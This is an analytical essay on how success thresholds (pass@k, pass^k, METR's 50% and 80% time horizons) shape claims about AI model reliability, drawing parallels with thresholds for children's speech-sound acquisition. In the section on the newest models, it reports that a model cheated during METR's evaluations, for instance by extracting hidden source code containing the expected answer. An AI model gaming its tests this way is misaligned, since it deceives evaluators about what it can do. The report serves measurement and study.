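Researchers can apply a rule such as "two passing checkpoints in a row" only if they know whether each checkpoint passed. When some of a model's runs succeed and others fail, they need an individual criterion, which sets how many runs must succeed before the model counts as able to do the task. Speech researchers face the same choice with a child who says *s* correctly in six of eight attempts. That is enough for Sander's customary production but not for mastery. Under the looser rule in *Red flags for speech impairment*, even one correct *s* could have been enough.

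### At least one success, or all of them

The *pass rate* is the share of a model's sampled runs that succeed. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two measures are far apart even for a modest number of runs.

| Pass rate on the task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
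|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 75% | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

By the same arithmetic, a child who gets *s* right three times in four would say all eight *s* sounds in a sentence correctly only one time in ten.

If a skill counts as acquired when the chosen measure reaches 90%, a model needs a per-run pass rate of 25% under pass@8 and 98.7% under pass^8. The log-odds of those two rates differ by 5.4, about two and a half times the difference between the log-odds of 50% and 90%. If the log-odds of success rise with the logarithm of training at a slope of 4, the model needs almost four times as much training to meet the stricter standard.

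Pass@k comes from research on generating code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into code. The system had a fixed number of attempts and could check each one by compiling the program and running it on test cases. It solved about 25% of the problems with its first translation and 44.7% with up to 100 attempts. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for agents that serve simulated shop and airline customers. A programmer can discard code that fails its tests, but an agent's mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight, takes effect immediately.

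To estimate either measure from n runs with c successes, researchers count the possible groups of k runs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed pass rate into the simpler formulas instead underestimates pass@k on average. For similar reasons, this overestimates pass^k.

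The counting estimates are right on average, but they can be far off for a single task. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true pass rate is 80%, however, that chance is 17%. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 for one task, though the errors tend to cancel when researchers average over many tasks.

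### When some tasks are harder than others

The simple formulas also fail if p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the other half. Its average pass rate, pass@k and pass^k are all 50% for every k, but putting the average into the formulas would wrongly give a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o had an average pass rate of 61% on the shop tasks. That would imply a pass^8 of 2% if all the tasks were equally hard, but Yao and colleagues found a pass^8 of nearly 25%.

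Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of its runs, nine points lower than Claude Opus 5, but solved only 17.6% of the tasks in all 20, which was 30 points lower.

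Qwen3.8-27B had an average pass rate of 51.7%. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on every run, so its results were mixed on more than three quarters of them. The number of tasks it is credited with therefore depends on whether one success is enough or every run must succeed.

Even when a model's score stays the same from run to run, the tasks it solves can change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's on-screen controls, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5% both times. On 17.3% of the tasks, it passed once and failed once.

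### How many runs does a threshold need?

A model that succeeds in every run of a test may still have a fairly low pass rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in n runs is pⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is above p, researchers need enough runs to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

The table gives the number of runs for several thresholds. The last column shows how many runs they need if one of them fails.

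| Pass rate to be exceeded | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

METR usually runs a model six times per task, and six successes in six runs support only a pass rate above about 61%. Speech norms rest on even less evidence about each child. If a child is tested on *s* in one word for each of three positions and says all three correctly, that supports only a rate above about 37%. A study of many children can still estimate their average accuracy well, but it can't show which of them are consistent.

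A test strict enough to exclude unreliable models will also fail many good ones. A model with a true pass rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, even though its rate is above 90%. A model needs a true rate of about 99.2% to have an 80% chance of passing.

The runs must also match the claim. If a model solves 299 different tasks, each on a single run, and the tasks are a random sample, researchers can be confident that its average pass rate on tasks like these is above 99%. They can't be that confident about any one of the tasks, because the model might solve it only half the time.

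### How consistent are current models?

The best current models are very but not perfectly consistent on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested how often leading models fail at things most people can do, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. From the results, they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, giving 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows six of the models.

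| Model | Average pass rate | All 16 answers correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered the original question in each group correctly only 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody measured how consistently one person would answer the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 16 correct answers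 in a row.

On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions they failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions they sometimes got right. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its group. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A tester who repeated a single question could therefore easily miss the one the model gets wrong. Speech researchers guard against a similar problem by requiring a sound in every word position.

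Agents working on longer tasks can be much less consistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It solved 24 at least once but only 12 every time, so requiring five successes instead of one would halve the number of tasks it is counted as able to do.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and a corrected set of τ-bench's airline tasks. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of its instructions. They turned off the models' random choice of words where they could, but the results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences in arithmetic and changes in server load.

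Rewording the instructions noticeably lowered many models' accuracy. In the latest results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy with reworded instructions ranges from 76% to 96% of their accuracy with the original ones. Most of them handled simulated technical faults well, though.

### Has reliability risen as fast as average success?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Their overall reliability score averages three measures: how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changes in its instructions or tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

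The measure of consistency affects this conclusion. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. A model whose pass rate on every task rose from 20% to 80% would have the same consistency score before and after, although its pass^5 would have risen from 0.03% to 33%.

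The tracker's scores fit this pattern. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has a consistency score of 0.80. The five agents with accuracies between 44% and 53% score between 0.55 and 0.73, while the four above 74% score between 0.81 and 0.87. A model's consistency score can therefore fall as its accuracy improves from poor to middling. Rabanser and colleagues chose their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the reliability scores. That makes sense for studying what kinds of failures a model has, but it means a slow rise in the score doesn't show that repeated success has risen slowly.

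Recent gains in reliability, measured by repeated success, have been larger than gains in accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the average pass rate on Humanity's First Exam rose by about 8 points, from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the chance of 16 correct answers in a row rose by 24 points, from 49.7% to 73.7%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a small change in a high pass rate has a large effect on the chance of a long run of successes.

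*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on diagnosing the causes of system failures. Each model attempted every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, depending on the method. But Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Most of Sol's advantage came from consistently solving cases that Luna solved only some of the time.

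### Does one success show that a model has the skill?

The case for counting any success is that a model cannot produce a long working program or a correct proof unless it has much of the required ability. If a compiler, a set of tests or a proof checker can identify the good answer, the failed attempts waste only time and money. One success can also be enough for someone who keeps trying to get harmful help. And if a skill shows up occasionally, more training or a better prompt may make it dependable. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after more training.

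Counting a question as passed if any run succeeds works badly when a model can guess. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass rate of 25%, so its pass@8 is 90%. A model that guesses among the options will often be right by chance, whereas a child who says every *th* as either *f* or *s* never will.

The case for requiring consistency is strongest when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect, as when the agent issues refunds or changes bookings on its own. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before its unpredictable failures stop mattering. Showing that a model exceeds those rates would take about 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure. Rabanser and his colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, but acknowledge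 that they could be wrong about how soon agents will become that reliable.

Consistency also makes failures easier to manage. If an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, its users can learn to give those tasks to someone else, but if it fails a random tenth, they have to check all of its work.

Neither pass@k nor pass^k gives a fixed standard for having a skill, because both depend on k. If a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, raising k moves its pass@k toward 100% and its pass^k toward zero. A required pass rate, such as more than half for customary production or at least 90% for a stricter standard, does not depend on the number of runs, so extra runs only make the measurement more precise.

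## How much does the threshold change the length of task a model can be said to do?

The best-known AI milestone with an explicit threshold is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is often about a fifth as long. GPT-5's 50% horizon was over two hours, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

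### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a log scale, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The current set has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks, as METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

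A model then attempts each task about six times, with tools for running code. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

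horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

This is the logarithmic version of the threshold rule for children's ages, except that a stricter threshold gives a shorter task instead of a later age. The direction differs because success falls as tasks get longer.

Task length therefore takes the place of age on the curve for a single model. METR considers time only afterwards, when it plots each model's horizon against its release date to see how fast horizons are growing.

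Nguyen and Fithian found across 26 models that, as with GPT-5, the percentage reflects differences between tasks more than between runs. If runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task should all agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. So an 80% horizon is closer to the length at which a model can do 80% of the tasks than to the length at which it does each task 80% of the time.

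### From 50% to 80%

The table gives both horizons for five models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, lists METR's 80% figures for the three models from 2025. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is back-calculated from percentage changes in a March 2026 METR research note.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 17% |
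| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 23% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10% |

METR used an earlier set of tasks for the three models from 2025, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 138 minutes on the earlier set and 214 minutes on the current one.

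The threshold can also change the date of a milestone such as "can do one-hour tasks". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on the current tasks. Opus 4.6 came out a year later with an 80% horizon of just over an hour. Requiring 80% success delays this milestone by up to a year, or by less if another model reached it before Opus 4.6.

A measured horizon also depends on which tasks and runs happen to be sampled. To estimate this uncertainty, METR refits the curve many times to random resamples of them and reports a 95% interval for each horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, which is about as large as the usual gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons.

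### The newest models and the longest tasks

Estimates become less certain as models approach the limit of the longest tasks in the set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and doesn't take the estimate literally. The upper limit is more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

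In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The test has too few long tasks to show reliably how far above 16 hours the horizon might be, a ceiling effect like the one in norm studies that include too few older children.

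METR (2026) ran into the same limit with the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was deciding what counts as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same standard set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert lists three possible 50% horizons:

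| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, so the scoring rule matters much more here than raising the threshold from 50% to 80%. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems most natural for someone who wants the work done as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly on the runs where it cheated.

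In November 2026, METR extended its tests with new tasks, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier, but judged none of the designs useful. On tasks like this, people have to decide where the bar is before they can calculate a success rate.

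### What would a 99% horizon be?

If the 80% horizon is 1/5 of the 50% horizon, the slope β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. Under the formula, the 90% horizon is then about 1/13 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in 2025. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

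chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

A model with a 10-hour horizon would succeed at half of 10-hour tasks and a quarter of 20-hour tasks. The table compares the two curves for this model.

| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 47 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 2.9 min | 8.7 min |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 52 seconds |

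Ord's figures for the 80%, 90% and 99% horizons are 0.32, 0.15 and 0.014 times the 50% horizon. The curves differ by a factor of 1.6 at 80% and three at 99%.

For a real model, the disagreement can be much larger. Opus 4.6's logistic curve has a shallow slope, which gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives about ten minutes. METR also tried a Weibull curve, a more general version of Ord's model in which the failure rate can rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve, but extending it to 99% gives roughly eight seconds. The longest of these three estimates is about 80 times the shortest.

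A 99% horizon calculated in this way therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve. The results that determine the 50% horizon of a leading model come from tasks that take people hours, and they contain almost no information about whether the model fails one 20-second task in 50 or one in 500. A model might also fail long tasks because its errors accumulate and very short ones because it misreads the question, in which case no single curve would describe both.

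The constant-failure curve is easier to test on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon. At five times that horizon, it gives a 3% chance of success, while the logistic curve with a slope of 0.86 gives 20%. Older models are useful for this test because METR has many tasks that far beyond their horizons. The 80% horizons in the earlier table are all less than 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the ratio a constant failure rate would give, which suggests that a constant rate is too simple. But METR calculated them from logistic curves, and errors in the human times tend to make them too low, so they are not an independent test.

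Even the 90% horizon is uncertain for current models. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the log-odds with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. If a model succeeds on 90% of these tasks, a small change in its success rate could move its 90% horizon from one end of the range to the other. METR's logistic curve gives Opus 4.6 a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes, in the middle of this range.

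METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. The result would also be more sensitive to the method and to broken tasks. If one short task in 50 had a faulty scoring program that rejected every answer, no model could reach 99% on such tasks.

A shortage of tasks makes it hard to show a pass rate above 99%. Doing so takes 299 straight successes, which should come from different tasks because repeated runs of one task usually give the same result. METR wrote only 66 tasks to cover very short work.

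A model may also have no 99% horizon. In a research note, METR cites evidence that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, and tries a curve that levels off at 99.5% to allow for similar slips by models. If a model's success rate levelled off at 98%, it would never reach 99%, however short the task, just as children may never reach the 90% threshold for articulation rate.

### Does the threshold change the trend?

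The threshold affects how long horizons are much more than how fast they grow. If every model had the same slope, raising the threshold would divide all their horizons by the same number. On a log scale, every point on METR's graph would move down by the same distance, and the *doubling time*, the time it takes for horizons to double, would not change.

GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out almost three years apart. In that time, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 200, doubling every 4.6 months, and the 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 110, doubling every 5.1 months. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 90%, but on this rough comparison it lengthens the doubling time by only about a tenth.

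The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows a similar pattern for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of task models could do was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate at 80% had fallen to 4.7 months. Three months of new results therefore changed the estimated trend far more than the threshold did. METR also reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%.

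If horizons grow at a steady rate, a stricter threshold delays the date when models reach a given task length. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The horizon at 50% success is about five times the horizon at 80%, so at that pace models reach a given length at 80% about ten months after they reach it at 50%. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.86, the delay relative to 50% is 16 months for 90% success and 33 months for 99%. With a constant failure rate, the delay for 99% is 26 months. At 99%, the two curves differ by a factor of three in task length but by only seven months in date, because horizons grow so quickly.

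These delays depend on the trend continuing. They also depend on the doubling time used. With METR's estimate of 89 days, based only on models released since 2024, the delay between 50% and 99% falls from 33 months to 22.

### Does it change the ranking?

Two models can swap ranks when the threshold changes, but only if their slopes differ. This seemed to happen in 2025. Before GPT-5 came out, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. A company could have chosen a different model depending on which threshold it used.

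However, the difference may be noise. METR's interval for Grok 4's 50% horizon was 48 to 235 minutes, and those for o3 and Claude Opus 4 lay almost entirely inside it. To test whether the differences in slope are real, METR compared its usual method, which estimates a separate slope for each model, with one that gives every model the same slope. It repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing tasks. The shared slope predicted better than any alternative METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

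If all models share a slope, their curves never cross, so their ranking is the same at every threshold. The better predictions suggest that METR has too few tasks to measure differences in slope well, though they don't prove that all models have exactly the same slope. They also suggest that a change in ranking between the 50% and 80% thresholds is weak evidence that one model is more dependable than another.

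Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve predicted even better. It also keeps the ranking the same at every threshold, but it changes how much improvement a longer horizon represents. Because tasks between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

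### The effect of fitting the curve differently

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its fitting method had used *regularisation*, a common statistical technique, to penalise steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

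Even the corrected curve may be too shallow, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a ten-second task, so a single failure there makes a flatter curve fit better. Few tasks are long enough to constrain the other end of the curve, so flattening it moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

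The table shows how other reasonable choices affect the two horizons for Opus 4.6. Some values are again worked back from METR's percentages.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
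| All three changes together | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 3 min |

The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon in the first row but almost a fifth in the second and the last, so some of the apparent effect of the threshold on Opus 4.6 may come from how METR fits the curve. Both horizons vary by a factor of about two across the rows. In absolute terms the 50% horizon varies more, with a range of more than six hours compared with about 45 minutes for the 80% horizon.

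The drop with private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can matter, and it considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The trend is steadier than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with several treatments of the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people usually differ. New tasks affected the trend more, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 when METR expanded its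 set from 170 tasks to 228.

### Is half the time good enough?

A 50% horizon is little help in judging whether someone can rely on a model, because few people would delegate work that had an even chance of failure and leave it unchecked. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a standard of 99.9% for unsupervised high-stakes work, which would reduce a ten-hour horizon to less than a minute on either of the two curves compared above.

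The main reason to use a 50% threshold is statistical, since the middle of the curve is the easiest part to measure, as it is for the ages at which children acquire speech sounds. A threshold that researchers can measure well is more useful for tracking progress than one that matches an employer's needs, especially if the trend is the same at both.

A higher threshold would not make the horizon a measure of dependable work either, because METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two with the highest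 scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities.

Whether a 50% success rate is demanding also depends on how often people succeed at the same tasks. METR's method leaves this out because it calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. If three out of four people fail a task and the fourth finishes in two hours, METR can record it as a two-hour task, and a model that passes it half the time has succeeded more often than the people did. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because the recorded times had understated the difficulty of the tasks that people failed.

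A fairer comparison would also measure people's time horizons, by plotting their success against task length as METR does for models. If skilled people had a 50% horizon of eight hours on these tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon would look impressive even though it fails often. This comparison would be difficult to make with METR's existing records because, as ErnestScribbler points out, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

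The comparison would also need people suited to the question. METR's participants know no more about a task's background than the models do, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the project would often be faster and probably fail less. A model could therefore match the contractor at every threshold and still be less reliable than the employee whose work it would take over.

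## Does a threshold make a gradual skill look sudden?

A threshold turns a rising score into a yes or a no, so a skill that improves a little every week seems to arrive on a single date. For speech sounds, listeners apply another threshold as they hear each sound, before anyone calculates a percentage.

### Differences that listeners can't hear

A *covert contrast* is a difference between two sounds that instruments can measure in a child's speech but adults don't hear. The tester writes down the same sound for both, so the child gets no credit for the progress.

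The classic evidence comes from pairs such as *d* and *t*. At the start of an English word, these differ mainly in *voice onset time*, the delay between the release of the consonant and the moment the vocal folds start vibrating, which is shorter for *d* than for *t*. Macken and Barton, in *The acquisition of the voicing contrast in English* (1980), recorded four children every two weeks from the age of about one and a half. At first the children used the same delay for both sounds in such a pair. Later the delays differed, but both still fell within the range that adults hear as one sound, usually the *d*. The difference came to resemble an adult's only after that.

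An invented example shows why this looks abrupt in transcriptions. Suppose a child lengthens the delay for *t* by 5 milliseconds a month, from 10 to 60 milliseconds, and adults hear *t* once the delay passes 30. The child's attempts vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Adults hear 2% of the attempts as *t* when the average delay is 20 milliseconds, 50% when it is 30 and 98% when it is 40. The child improves steadily for ten months, but nearly all of the change in the transcriptions happens between months two and six.

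In the draft paper *Contrast and covert contrast*, Li, Edwards and Beckman looked for hidden differences between *s* and *sh* in two- and three-year-olds learning English, and between *s* and a similar *sh* in children learning Japanese. They credited a child with the contrast if at least 75% of the child's attempts at each sound were correct. Of the children who fell short, four of 15 English speakers and two of 18 Japanese speakers still made a measurable difference, although the transcriber had consistently written the same sound for both. The main cue for adults is the pitch of the hiss, but most of these children separated the sounds by another property.

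Some of these six cases could be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared five acoustic measures for each child. If each comparison used the usual 5% level and the measures were independent, about 23% of children with no contrast would still show a difference on at least one. Six of 33 is 18%, so the study can't establish how common covert contrast is. Macken and Barton's evidence is stronger in one respect, because they followed the same children over time. But some children may not go through such a stage. *Covert contrast in the acquisition of English /ɹ/* followed one child learning to separate *r* from *w*, and the transcriptions closely matched the acoustic measurements.

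### Right on one attempt, wrong on the next

Olmsted (1971), in *Out of the Mouth of Babes*, asked whether children acquire a sound suddenly or gradually. Most earlier researchers had assumed that a child either had a sound or lacked it. Olmsted pointed out that their tests made this conclusion almost inevitable. If a child gets only one attempt at a sound, the score can only change from wrong to right, however slowly the child improves.

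Olmsted's team recorded 100 children, nearly all under four, and scored every attempt at each sound. On average across the sounds, 50.8% of the children who attempted a sound got it right on some attempts and wrong on others. The table shows the results for *s*, excluding six children who never attempted it and two whose speech was almost perfect.

| Age in months | Children | Always wrong | Sometimes right | Always right |
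|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 24–29 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| 30–35 | 25 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 36–41 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 42 and over | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

In every age band, most of the children are in the middle column, but that column covers a wide range. A child who gets *s* right 90% of the time has a 69% chance of making at least one mistake in 11 attempts, which is about the average number in these recordings. Olmsted also combined results from different positions in a word, so some children may have been reliable at the start of words and unreliable at the end. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that children learn a sound all at once.

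### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models up to a certain size do no better than chance on tasks that test such an ability, and larger ones do much better. If so, developers can't use tests of small models to predict what a large one will be able to do.

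In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly with size while an all-or-nothing score seems to jump. When they plotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

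If an answer needs ten steps, and each is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰. The same formula gives the probability of ten successful runs in a row.

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it brings the share of whole answers that are right to only 11%. A further rise to 99% per step brings that share to 90%.

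This scoring delays the rise more than it steepens it. If step accuracy follows a logistic curve, whole-answer accuracy reaches 50% only when step accuracy reaches 93%. But whole-answer accuracy still takes about three quarters as long as step accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%, so the scoring alone doesn't make a slow rise sudden.

Much of the remaining apparent suddenness comes from gaps in size between the models. Suppose each model is ten times as large as the one before, and the odds of a correct step also rise tenfold each time.

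| Relative size | Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 92% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

The two smallest models look equally incapable, though one gets five times as many steps right as the other. The third then seems to gain the ability suddenly. If more model sizes in between were tested, the same scoring would show a steep but continuous climb.

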